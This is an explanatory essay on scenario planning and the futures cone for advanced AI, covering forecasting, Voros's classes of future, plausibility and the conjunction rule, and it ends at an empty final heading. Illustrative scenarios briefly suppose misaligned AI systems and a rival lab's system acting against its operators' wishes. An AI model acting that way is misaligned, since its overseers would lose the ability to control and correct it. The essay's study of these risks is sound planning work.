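# Scenario planning for advanced AI with the futures cone

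## Why scenarios are used for advanced AI

Scenario planning is a family of methods for making decisions when nobody can confidently predict the future. Planners describe several different futures in some detail and then assess how each of their plans would fare in each one. Military analysts, oil companies and governments have worked this way for more than half a century. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies should steer AI development, adopted the approach more recently. The futures cone, a diagram that sorts ideas about the future by how credible they look today, helps planners choose which futures to describe.

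### Forecasts and scenarios

A scenario is an internally consistent description of one way the future could unfold. Planners use scenarios to test plans, not to predict, and usually work with a small group of them, called a scenario set. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date and a probability, and anyone can check it once the date has passed. Both depend on drivers, which are factors that shape the future under study, such as the pace of AI progress or the number of companies that can build the strongest systems.

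Suppose a government wants to prepare for AI systems that can complete, without human help, software projects that would take an engineer several weeks. A forecaster might, for example, put the chance of such a system by the end of 2028 at 60%. If the forecaster makes many such forecasts, the government can later check whether events given a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time.

A scenario about the same development might begin in early 2028, when a company finds that its newest system can finish such projects. The company keeps the system for its own research and doesn't tell regulators. Rivals guess what has happened from its hiring freeze and cut short their own safety tests to catch up. The government finds out in the autumn, after the few officials able to judge the system have left for industry. This scenario has no probability attached, but a planner can use it to test a policy.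 A law requiring safety tests before public release would achieve nothing here because the company never releases the system, but a law that applies from first internal use might help. The scenario reveals a gap that the forecast would not have revealed, though it doesn't indicate how much the government should spend on closing it.

Scenarios matter most under deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, defines this as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the main forces at work affect each other, what probabilities to put on the key variables, and how to value the outcomes. A car insurer faces ordinary uncertainty because it can estimate the odds from past accidents. AI policy involves all three kinds of deep uncertainty. Researchers dispute how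 much AI systems will speed up AI research, and they give very different dates for the same milestone. A security official and an investor may also want different outcomes.

Much of the AI literature plans for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, traces this definition to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed it in 2016. (Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and the researchers directed and checked it.) Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas the report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The two could arrive years apart. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four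 decades after factories first adopted electricity. The lag for AI could be shorter because software spreads faster than electrical wiring.

### From nuclear war to oil

Histories of the practice, including SRI's *Scenario planning*, usually begin with Herman Kahn. He joined RAND in 1947, when it was a research arm of the US Air Force, and worked on nuclear strategy. As Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* points out, nobody had ever fought the kind of war he was planning for, so generals' experience was of little use. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank that became known for its scenarios.

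Kahn's school wanted to use imagination in a disciplined way. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation of interest, and says it is not a predictive device. Working through a scenario forces the analyst to consider details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion. A scenario can also serve as an artificial case history where real cases are scarce, which applies directly to transformative AI because it has no past cases. The same text acknowledges that scenarios may be of little or no help with possibilities they leave out.

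Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how he and his colleague Edward Newland developed scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. From 1965 Shell planned with a system that looked six years ahead and in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. Longer studies then suggested that the oil market would change from a buyers' market to a sellers' market. An early experiment at Shell's French company produced four scenarios by combining two obvious uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether France would liberalise its oil regime, but managers could do nothing with them. The planners then separated what was still open from what was already settled. Wack compares the settled developments to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, because anyone who has seen it fall knows that something extraordinary will reach the towns downstream within days.

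For oil, the equivalent of the rain was that the exporting countries with the largest reserves could not usefully spend extra income, so they had no reason to keep raising production. In September 1972, Shell's planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. One family assumed a supply disruption around 1975. The other assumed that enough oil would be available, and the planners built it to show how much would have to go right. One scenario in this second family depended on three separate, extremely unlikely developments. Top management took notice, but Wack concedes that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. He concluded that a good document was not enough and that scenarios had to change how managers saw the world. The 1973 scenarios were designed to do this, and the oil embargo that October convinced most of the remaining doubters.

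Shell's 1972 scenarios missed the timing of the rise in oil prices by about two years, but they succeeded partly because Shell's planners were confident that prices were bound to rise. Harvard Business Review (2013) remarks that Shell-style scenario planning was never really about predicting the future, which is true of the timing but not of the price rise itself. AI planners have less to build on. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power and capital investment have real predictive value, but it is hard to name anything about AI in the 2030s that is as settled as a country's oil reserves were in 1972.

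### The case for scenarios in AI governance

Calls to apply these methods to AI predate the current boom in policy work. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) recommended them for charting routes to human-level AI. A 2009 workshop of 13 specialists had failed to agree on a roadmap because each tended to favour a route that matched their own research. The fullest argument for using them came in 2024 from Corin Katzke, writing for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk from AI.

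One premise behind using scenarios is that neither expertise nor forecasting skill yields reliable forecasts of AI. Katzke cites a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, who warned against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. Respondents disagreed widely, and their answers varied with the wording of the questions. In the 2023 round, Sarma and colleagues report, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap makes sense, because automation also requires firms to adopt the machines, but the gap is too wide for a planner to ignore.

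Skilled forecasters without AI expertise had trouble as well. They like to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but a transition to transformative AI has no base rate. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus found that its predictions only narrowly beat chance. Other analysts, looking at a different set of AI questions, thought "narrowly" was too harsh. Katzke gives a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster would score 0 and a person who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the platform did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions,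 together in a tournament on existential risk. After months of debate, the two groups' views on AI still had not converged.

This evidence supports a narrower premise than Katzke's, because it is strongest for failures to predict distant and unprecedented events. Sarma and colleagues say that prediction platforms have a strong record of calibration on well-specified questions about the near term, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often things happen. Avin (2024) surveys methods in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* and similarly concludes that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that several can widen the range of futures people consider and so reduce unpleasant surprises.

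Planners have to choose strategies for advanced AI while its future is still uncertain, rather than wait for forecasts to improve. Convergence Analysis makes this argument in a research agenda published the same year as Katzke's essay, which leaves it mostly implicit. Transformative AI might arrive within ten years, and futures in which it does are among the most dangerous because society would have little time to adapt. Sarma and colleagues compare planning under this uncertainty to defence planning, where officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first settling how probable it is.

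The premise about time in Katzke's argument is sound for some decisions but weak for others. Dangerous capabilities can do harm before a system is in wide use, so security measures at AI laboratories cannot wait for proof. But Sarma and colleagues think policy on jobs and retraining can respond to effects once they appear in the labour market.

When nobody can predict which future will happen and some choices cannot wait, the remaining option is to compare strategies across several futures. Lempert and colleagues recommend robust strategies, which perform acceptably in all the futures considered even if they are best in none. The usual practice is to write a small set of scenarios, but they argue that any such set is bound to be wrong about the long-term future, and they would have computers generate hundreds or even millions instead. The standard defence of a small set is that an inaccurate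 scenario can still reveal that a plan would fail, but a set can do this only if it includes the kind of future in which the plan fails.

### The objection from forecasting

Katzke admits that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that someone must then decide which scenarios are more likely. A forecaster can fairly ask why the planners did not estimate those odds in the first place. Forecasters can score their probabilities and learn from the results, but a scenario that never happens has not been refuted, so its writer learns nothing from it. According to an article on Lawfare, a national security law site, Henry Kissinger asked for "estimates of the relevant betting odds" in 1973, yet the US government still relies on expert opinion, war games and scenario exercises while its forecasting remains underdeveloped.

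Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, trace the dispute between scenario planners and forecasters to a disagreement about what can be known. Scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge anything but plausibility, while forecasters think they can calculate odds. Tetlock and Scoblic propose using both approaches, as they had already done in *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic, 2020).

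In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turn the proposal into a procedure, developed between RAND and Metaculus. A team first chooses the topic and writes scenarios using the usual methods. It breaks each scenario down into drivers, and each driver into observable signs that it is changing, called signals. From the signals, the team writes questions with clear answers and keeps those whose answers would be most useful to the decision. Forecasters assign probabilities to the questions, and the team uses these to update the scenarios, re-examining its assumptions whenever an answer is surprising. It then briefs policymakers and repeats the process.

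In the secretive-company scenario, one driver is how long laboratories keep their best systems to themselves. A growing delay between first internal use and public release would be a signal. Planners might ask forecasters whether any leading company will disclose, before July 2027, that it used a model internally for more than six months before releasing it. If forecasters put the chance at 5% and it happens anyway, the planners have misjudged the driver and should revise every scenario that depends on it.

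This answers much of the objection, because forecasters get the short, checkable questions they do well on, while the scenario covers the long chain of events. It leaves open whether the scenarios themselves should carry probabilities, and the paper describes the approach as exploratory. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Questions about how likely an event is under a particular policy would be more useful, and thinking of them takes something like a scenario.

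### How quickly a scenario set ages

Sarma and colleagues count four major model releases in the 25 days from 17 November to 11 December 2025, one each from xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. That December METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. By May 2026 METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI also moved, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

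AI scenarios can go out of date much faster than Shell's did. A new oil facility took about five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off, so a scenario set could stay useful for years. An AI scenario set from December 2025 assumed that AI systems were still some years from doing a full working day of software work independently, but they could do so by the following May. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they suggest deciding in advance which events should force a rethink. Two of their examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research.

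## The futures cone and its classes of future

An AI scenario set can go out of date within months, so its users need to know how likely each future looked when planners wrote the set. The futures cone gives planners terms for recording this. It is a diagram of a cone on its side, with its tip at the present, widening towards the future, and with narrower cones inside it. The futures that look most likely today lie along the centre, and the outlandish ones lie near the edge.

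### Voros's classes

The best-known version of the cone comes from the Australian foresight analyst Voros, whose *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017) defines seven classes of future. The table below lists them from broadest to narrowest, with the preferable class last because it depends on values. The examples are imaginary and show how one official, late in 2026, might sort ideas about AI in 2035.

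| Class | Voros's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | Everything beyond the present moment, including futures nobody can imagine | For the unimagined part, nobody can give one |
| Preposterous | Futures we judge ridiculous or impossible, or say will never happen | Every leading AI company deletes its models and leaves the business |
| Possible | Futures that might happen, given knowledge we do not yet have but might gain | Engineers can prove that an AI system will never deceive its users |
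| Plausible | Futures that could happen, given how we now think the world works | The United States and China inspect each other's data centres |
| Probable | Futures that are likely to happen, usually on the strength of current trends | AI systems write most of the code at most software firms |
| Projected | The single baseline in which the past simply continues | AI systems improve, and firms adopt them, at today's rates |
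| Preferable | Futures that someone thinks ought to happen | AI systems take over dangerous jobs, and the workers keep their incomes |

"Plausible" here has the meaning given in the table, though the scenario literature uses it in other ways. Voros also tried an eighth class, the predicted future, for whatever someone claims will happen. He dropped it after a few years because it made people less open to other possibilities.

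Voros treats the classes as nested sets, so a probable future is also plausible, possible and potential. In practice, people give an idea the name of the narrowest class it fits. The nesting works if the outermost cone marks the limit of what people can imagine and "preposterous" applies only to the ring just inside that limit. If the preposterous class contained the narrower ones, a probable future would also be preposterous, and nobody judges the same future both impossible and likely. Futures that nobody can imagine lie outside the cone, in a region Voros compares to the darkness beyond a car's headlights. A preferable future can lie anywhere inside the cone, because people have to imagine a future before they can want it.

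The projected future, or baseline, can be the most likely single future and still probably not happen. Voros says it could count as the most probable of the probable futures. *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022), a review of 14 published cones, quotes Herman Kahn's line that "the most likely future isn't". Suppose a baseline assumes that ten independent trends will continue, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten continue is 0.9^10, or about 35%, while the chance that one particular trend stops and the other nine continue is under 4%. Every other combination is even less likely. AI trends are not independent, since a fall in investment would slow several at once, and this raises the chance that they all continue together. Even so, a planner who prepares only for the baseline is taking a large risk.

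### Judgements at one moment

Each placement in the cone is a judgement made at a particular time, so an idea can change class. Voros's standard example is the Apollo 11 Moon landing, which passed through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it happened. In a 1920 editorial, the *New York Times* mocked the idea that a rocket could work in the vacuum of space. By early 1969, after astronauts had flown round the Moon and back, a landing was close to being the projected future.

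People also disagreed about whether the Moon landing was preferable. Chambers, in *Around the future in eighty worlds*, points out that civil rights activists objected to the millions spent on Apollo when many Americans could not afford food or housing. Labelling the landing "preferable" in a cone for the 1960s therefore requires specifying who preferred it.

### From the US Army to Voros

Futurists classified ideas about the future before anyone drew a cone. In the 1970s many of them spoke of possible, probable and preferable futures, and in 1978 Henchey discussed these three classes and a fourth, plausible futures.

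The cone came from American military planning. Gall and colleagues think a group in the Department of Defense most likely developed it in late 1986. Charles Taylor, a futurist at the US Army War College, published it as the "cone of plausibility". In *Creating Strategic Visions* (1990), he offered it to future commanders who were used to thinking only days, weeks or months ahead.

*Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* (Taylor, 1993) uses an upright cone, with a base called "today", to project four scenarios to 2005 and 2020. In one of them the United States turns isolationist, and in another it keeps the peace around the world with a large army. A scenario belongs inside the cone if planners can trace it step by step from the present to the target year and back. Wild cards, which Taylor defines as scenarios built on disruptive, aberrant, catastrophic or anomalous events,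 lie outside the cone by definition. They can still enter it at any time, and planners must then suspend their scenarios until they can establish a new baseline. Taylor also drew a second cone that opens backwards from the present and contains several plausible pasts.

In 1994 Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold, writing about the future of health, combined Henchey's four classes of future with a cone on its side. Voros began using an early version of the diagram in 2000 and learned of Taylor's work only some years later. In the version he published in 2003, the possible was still the outermost class inside the cone.

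Voros later added the preposterous class because the possible did not seem big enough and did not account for how vehemently some people refused even to consider certain ideas. He credits two influences. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke held that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go beyond them into the impossible. The futurist James Dator held that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous. Voros proposed calling the line between the possible and the preposterous the Clarke-Dator boundary in *On examining Preposterous! futures*, a 2015 post on his blog, The Voroscope. Gall and colleagues trace the boundary to Stuart Candy's 2010 dissertation, where Candy drew the edge of the possible as something that ideas can cross.

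Dator's law does not help identify which ridiculous ideas deserve attention, since most of them are wrong. Voros has a better argument for the preposterous class, which is that people who say something will never happen are usually relying on an unstated assumption. An official might dismiss the idea that the United States would nationalise its leading AI company, perhaps assuming that the company sells an ordinary commercial product. If its newest system could disable a foreign power grid, that assumption would fail, and nationalisation would move from preposterous to plausible without any change in the law or in the official's politics.

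### One claim and three judges

None of the three judges below has placed the claim "AI research is fully automated by 2030" in the cone, so we have to infer each judge's classification from what they have said about related matters.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (The Decoder, May 2026). Allowing more time can't lower the chance, so his estimate for 2030 must be at least roughly 60%. If that counts as fully automated AI research, then he considers fully automated AI research by 2030 probable.

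The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. Half of 80% gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, though this is approximate because the two medians come from separate questions. The chance by 2030 must be lower, so the median expert would not class arrival by then as probable. The low probability doesn't settle whether it is plausible or only possible, which depends on whether the experts think it needs knowledge that nobody has yet.

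Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, September 2026). If automating all AI research requires human-level intelligence, his view implies that it also requires a different kind of AI. That would put the claim in the possible class, or in the preposterous class if he thinks 2030 is far too early for that kind of AI to mature.

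These forecasts are about different things, which partly explains why they differ. The event Clark forecasts could happen once, at one company, while people went on doing most AI research everywhere else. The institute's definition of general intelligence is far more demanding, since it requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate its own research long before it met that standard. LeCun's remark is about a method and gives no date. The three forecasters could disagree less than their classes suggest, but nobody can tell how much less until they answer the same question. The median expert is a statistic, and the individual panel members' views may fall into several classes.

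### What the critics say

All 14 cones that Gall and colleagues compared widen along a straight time axis. In a comment on Voros's post, John Verdon objected that this shape encourages people to expect steady change, whereas real change can be exponential, or can build gradually and then happen suddenly, as when water turns to ice. The objection affects even the projected future. Suppose the longest task that an AI system can complete grew from 8 hours to 16 over the past year. A planner who continues this trend by adding 8 hours every year will project 48 hours four years from now, while one who continues it by doubling every year will project 256.

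Gall and colleagues responded by drawing a cone whose sides curve outwards. They reason that a path into the future can change direction at any point, and that each point opens a new cone. The area of a straight cone's mouth grows with the square of its length, so it is four times as large after twenty years as after ten. If instead every future splits in two each year, there are about a thousand paths after ten years and about a million after twenty. A flared cone suits this branching better, but it is still smooth, and Gall and colleagues accept that it cannot show ruptures. Taylor was more flexible in his text than in his drawing, writing that trends may bend or stop and that new ones may replace them.

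It may be a mistake to draw the cone widening with time. *Time and Possibility*, an essay from the University of Turku, argues that the probable and the plausible should shrink with distance and eventually vanish, because our knowledge supports fewer claims about later dates. The range of possible futures may also narrow, since a nuclear or climate catastrophe would close off most of them. The argument about knowledge is compatible with a widening cone if the outer width shows what we cannot rule out, which grows with distance while what we have good reason to expect shrinks. A planner might therefore have several probable AI futures for 2028 and none for 2050, and should leave the probable part of the cone empty at 2050.

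The cone also starts from a single point, as if everyone agreed about the present. Chambers argues that this hides how differently people experience the present and erases the past that produced it. She mentions a design exercise by Howell and colleagues in which participants look through a cone from both ends and then wear it as a dunce cap. With AI, the problem is partly that people know different facts. Staff at a company may already be working with a system that regulators have never heard of and could consider a preposterous future. The two groups' cones would then start from different points and contain different futures.

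Christophilopoulos (2021), in *Special Relativity Theory Expands the Futures Cone's Conceptualisation of the Futures*, asks who stands at the cone's tip and whether the cone shows everyone's futures or one observer's. He answers by using the light cone from physics, which contains every event that a given event could affect at or below the speed of light. This boundary doesn't depend on the observer's opinion, but it no longer separates futures into classes. Light could circle the Earth about seven times in a second, so the boundary excludes almost nothing for a planner concerned with events on Earth. Gall and colleagues suggest a more modest change, in which planners label the preferable futures with the group that prefers them and its reasons. The same label would help in every other class, as the three judges show.

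Verdon also objects that "probable" makes sense only when we know all the outcomes in advance, as we do with a die. This goes too far for yes-or-no questions. A forecaster can estimate the probability that AI research will be fully automated by 2030 without listing every way it might happen. The objection is much stronger against calling a whole scenario probable, because nobody has a complete list of the alternatives.

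A future can also be likely in one respect and outlandish in another. For example, in a scenario where AI systems do most AI research and the United States and China jointly run the only laboratory, Clark might find the technology probable, but almost any diplomat would find the politics preposterous. The usual cone cannot show both judgements because it places each future at a single distance from the centre. In *Re-dimensionalizing the Futures Cone*, Merzbacher and Carpenter-Urquhart propose extending the cone to many dimensions.

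### The cone as a source of questions

Defenders of the cone can accept much of this because they do not claim that it models how the future unfolds. Gall and colleagues say that nobody should confuse it with a method for developing scenarios. Voros finds his classes most useful in a group discussion that works outwards from the projected to the preposterous. The leader picks a question to suit how open the thinking needs to be. Asking what current trends imply for the next 12 months gets more cautious answers than asking which "impossible" things might happen.

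A futures cone can prompt useful questions even if its geometry is wrong. A team discussing the automation of AI research could first ask what will happen if systems keep improving at their present rate, and then what might slow them down for reasons we already understand, such as a shortage of electricity. It could next ask what discovery would bring full automation sooner than anyone expects, and finally which outcome would make everyone in the room laugh, and why.

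This defence is weaker when people use the picture to measure. Alberta CoLab's *Cone of Plausibility*, a workshop guide from a Canadian public-sector design group, calls the cone a visual aid and warns that it rests on the participants' subjective views. Participants then plot how far each scenario lies from the probable future, in a session that may last only half an hour. A minister who sees the finished diagram may mistake those distances for evidence. Gall and colleagues report great success explaining the cone to people outside the field, but they did not test whether it led anyone to consider more futures than a plain list of questions.

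The questions are most useful to people who feel sure of their answer. A team could ask someone who shares Clark's view what would have to be true for people to still be doing most AI research in 2030. The answer might be a shortage of computing power, or a stage of research at which AI systems keep failing. Someone who shares LeCun's view could say what a language model would have to do to change their mind. Either answer would give the team something definite to watch for.

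## What makes a scenario plausible

Planners present their scenarios as plausible, rarely as likely, and leave out futures they consider implausible. Voros calls a future plausible if it could happen given how we now think the world works, but other people use the word more loosely. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, observed that futurists often use these three terms interchangeably. According to *Understanding “plausibility”*, a later paper on scenarios for emerging technologies, the field still hasn't agreed on what plausibility means or how to apply it.

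A planner who calls a scenario plausible may mean that it is consistent with what we know, that it is probable enough to matter, or that its audience finds it credible. One scenario can meet some of these standards and fail others.

### Take-Off as a test case

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios for British policymakers. In the most extreme, called Take-Off, AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The economy grows substantially and many people lose their jobs. Developers race each other and neglect safety, so misaligned systems, which pursue aims nobody intended, pose severe risks.

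The philosopher Gregor Betz has worked out what it means for a future to be consistent with what we know, mainly with climate science in mind. He calls such a future "possible", where Voros would call it plausible. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), Betz argued that forecasters who cannot give reliable probabilities should at least distinguish between types of possibility. In his chapter *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), he calls a possibility "verified" once someone has shown that it is consistent with current knowledge, even though it may never happen, and "falsified" once someone has shown that current knowledge rules it out.

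Nobody has falsified the Take-Off scenario, since no known law of nature prevents machines from outperforming experts by 2030. Verifying it would be harder, because someone would have to show, for example, that companies could build enough chips and power stations in time.

Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, warns against assuming that a future is impossible because nobody has shown that it is possible. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took its range for future sea-level rise entirely from climate models that left out a key cause, the melting of the polar ice sheets. Nobody had shown that a rise above that range was possible, but nobody had ruled it out. Betz also warns against the opposite mistake of accepting a future as possible merely because a computer model produced it. If the model relies on assumptions that we know to be false, its results may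 contradict what we know. The same applies to models of how fast AI could improve itself.

Consistency with what we know is a weak test when we know little, because we can rule out few claims. Almost any story about AI in 2030 would pass. Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013) apply a stricter test in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, counting a scenario as sufficiently plausible only if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable".

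How probable a scenario must be to count as plausible depends on the decision. For someone who cares only about average costs, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of the event. If a security agency could spend £20 million on a plan that would save the country £2 billion should AI become as capable as it does in Take-Off, the plan is worthwhile if the chance of this is above 1% (£20 million divided by £2 billion). A county council might be deciding whether to cancel a new office block. Cancelling would cost £10 million and save £25 million if AI became that capable and the council needed far fewer staff, so the council should cancel only if the chance is above 40%. If both accept an estimate of 5%, the agency should treat this level of capability as plausible, and the council can ignore it.

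How plausible a scenario seems depends on who is reading it. In a survey published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, 46% of foreign policy experts thought the ability to develop the most advanced AI would remain with a few actors by 2035, while 54% thought it would spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose anything in between. A scenario in which three companies control advanced AI in 2035 would seem natural to nearly half of these experts and wrong to the rest. The council suspects that the experts split because they hold incompatible views of the technology, with one group expecting progress to keep requiring more data and computing power and the other expecting breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap. More information may not settle such disputes. Sarma and colleagues note that people with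 similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

An analyst at the security agency could therefore call Take-Off plausible because nothing we know rules it out and a 5% chance is enough to justify the plan. The minister might still find it absurd after years of exaggerated sales pitches about AI. The planners' response should depend on which standard the scenario fails. If it contradicts something we know, they should rewrite it. If it is too improbable for a particular decision, they can set it aside for that decision. If the minister doesn't believe it, they may need to explain how today's world could lead to it.

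### More detail, less probability

A scenario is more convincing when it explains how the world could get there, but every step that has to happen makes it less probable. By the conjunction rule in probability theory, two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. To find the probability of a whole story, we multiply the probability of its first step by the probability of each later step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The table shows this calculation for an invented story in which every step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened.

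| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company automates most of its AI research | 80% | 80% |
| Its systems start to improve much faster than its rivals' | 80% | 64% |
| The company keeps its newest system secret | 80% | 51% |
| Rivals find out and cut short their safety tests | 80% | 41% |
| A rival's system acts against its operators' wishes | 80% | 33% |
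| Governments fail to agree on a response | 80% | 26% |

No step in the table looks doubtful, but the whole story has only about a one in four chance of happening. It may still feel more believable than the bare claim that governments will fail to agree on a response to an AI incident, because the earlier steps give the failure a cause.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though any future with both events also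 includes the suspension. Professional forecasting experience therefore does not reliably protect against the effect.

The rule can mislead sceptics too. If each step in the table were 95% likely instead of 80%, the whole story would have a 74% chance, so the result depends heavily on how carefully someone estimates each step. People can easily judge a late step as if it had to happen in today's world, forgetting that the earlier steps would have made it more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The calculation also covers only one route. At 80% per step, there is a 74% chance that at least one step doesn't happen, but governments could still fail to agree after some other incident.

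Planners can avoid much of this trouble by estimating the probability of the outcome that matters to their decision instead of the whole scenario. An employment ministry, for example, needs the probability of widespread job losses rather than that of Take-Off. Such losses also happen in another of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, Transformation Economy, where AI progress merely continues at its current pace. They must therefore be at least as probable as either scenario, and are almost certainly more probable.

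### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its report. Its description of the scenarios suggests one reason. Dividing 100% among several scenarios makes sense only if they exclude each other and cover every outcome. The report's five scenarios do neither, because the real future will contain elements of each and could move from one to another. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s for similar reasons. The British scenarios also leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. A probability for any one scenario would therefore apply only if the government took no action.

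This argument, like Verdon's objection to the word "probable", still allows probabilities for simpler claims. The same report groups its scenarios by whether, by 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. These levels barely overlap, so a forecaster could give them 25%, 50% and 20%, and keep 5% for anything the levels miss. The report also expresses likelihood in words, stating in its key findings that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the market. One reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%.

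Betz argues that a probability should guide a decision only if evidence supports it. Experts can give a figure for almost anything, including questions on which they have no relevant experience. He uses the term "guru fallacy" for accepting such figures without checking that the experts are competent on the question. One study of climate scientists found that their stated beliefs broke the rules of probability.

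*Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* replies that arguments of this kind justify, at most, deciding case by case whether to use probabilities. This is a good reply for AI, because Betz's objection is strong against assigning a probability to the whole of Take-Off and much weaker against assigning one to AI systems passing a particular test by next summer.

Some scenario planners want to replace probability with another measure. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed asking how surprised we would be if something happened. Unlike probabilities, degrees of surprise don't have to add up to 100%. Five incompatible futures can all be entirely unsurprising, and adding a sixth doesn't make the others more surprising. This suits a set of scenarios that nobody believes is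 complete. But if a ministry had money to prepare for only one of five unsurprising futures, the measure wouldn't show which was more likely.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025, with supporting estimates of when AI would reach particular milestones. The group has updated its forecasts since. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

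One reason to publish numbers is that planners cannot avoid weighing futures against each other. If the security agency rejects its £20 million plan purely on value for money, it is acting as though the chance of AI reaching Take-Off's level of capability is below 1%. If it writes that figure down, other people can challenge it and, once the date has passed, check it. The statisticians O'Hagan and Oakley, quoted in Betz's chapter, go further and hold that probability is in principle "uniquely appropriate for the representation and quantification of all forms of uncertainty".

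However, the agency may have rejected the plan because it lacked the money or legal power to act, in which case its decision isn't evidence of what it believed. Nobody can check an estimate for 2035 until years after the decisions that relied on it. An honest probability for a detailed scenario will also usually be tiny because of the conjunction rule, so a careless reader may dismiss the danger the scenario describes.

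Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think the field should stop treating plausibility and probability as a choice between two camps, and they offer what they call tentative proposals for combining them. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate.

Planners can put a rough range on a simple claim and check whether the decision changes within it. Suppose officials agree only that the chance of AI reaching Take-Off's level of capability by 2030 is between 2% and 20%. The security agency should go ahead with its plan, because even 2% is above its 1% threshold, and the council should keep its office block, because even 20% is below its 40% threshold. Both can decide now without agreeing on an exact figure. A college that could redesign its courses for £5 million, and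 would save £50 million if AI became that capable, has a threshold of 10%. This falls inside the range, so the college has good reason to pay for better evidence or to start with one course.

Ranges are much less useful for long stories. If each of the six steps in the table had a chance between 60% and 90%, the whole story would have a chance between about 5% and 53%. The ends of a range are also judgements, and people who want to look confident will make the range too narrow. Even so, a range for a simple claim is more useful to the agency, the council and the college than a precise figure or no figure.

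### Judgements of AI progress against the record

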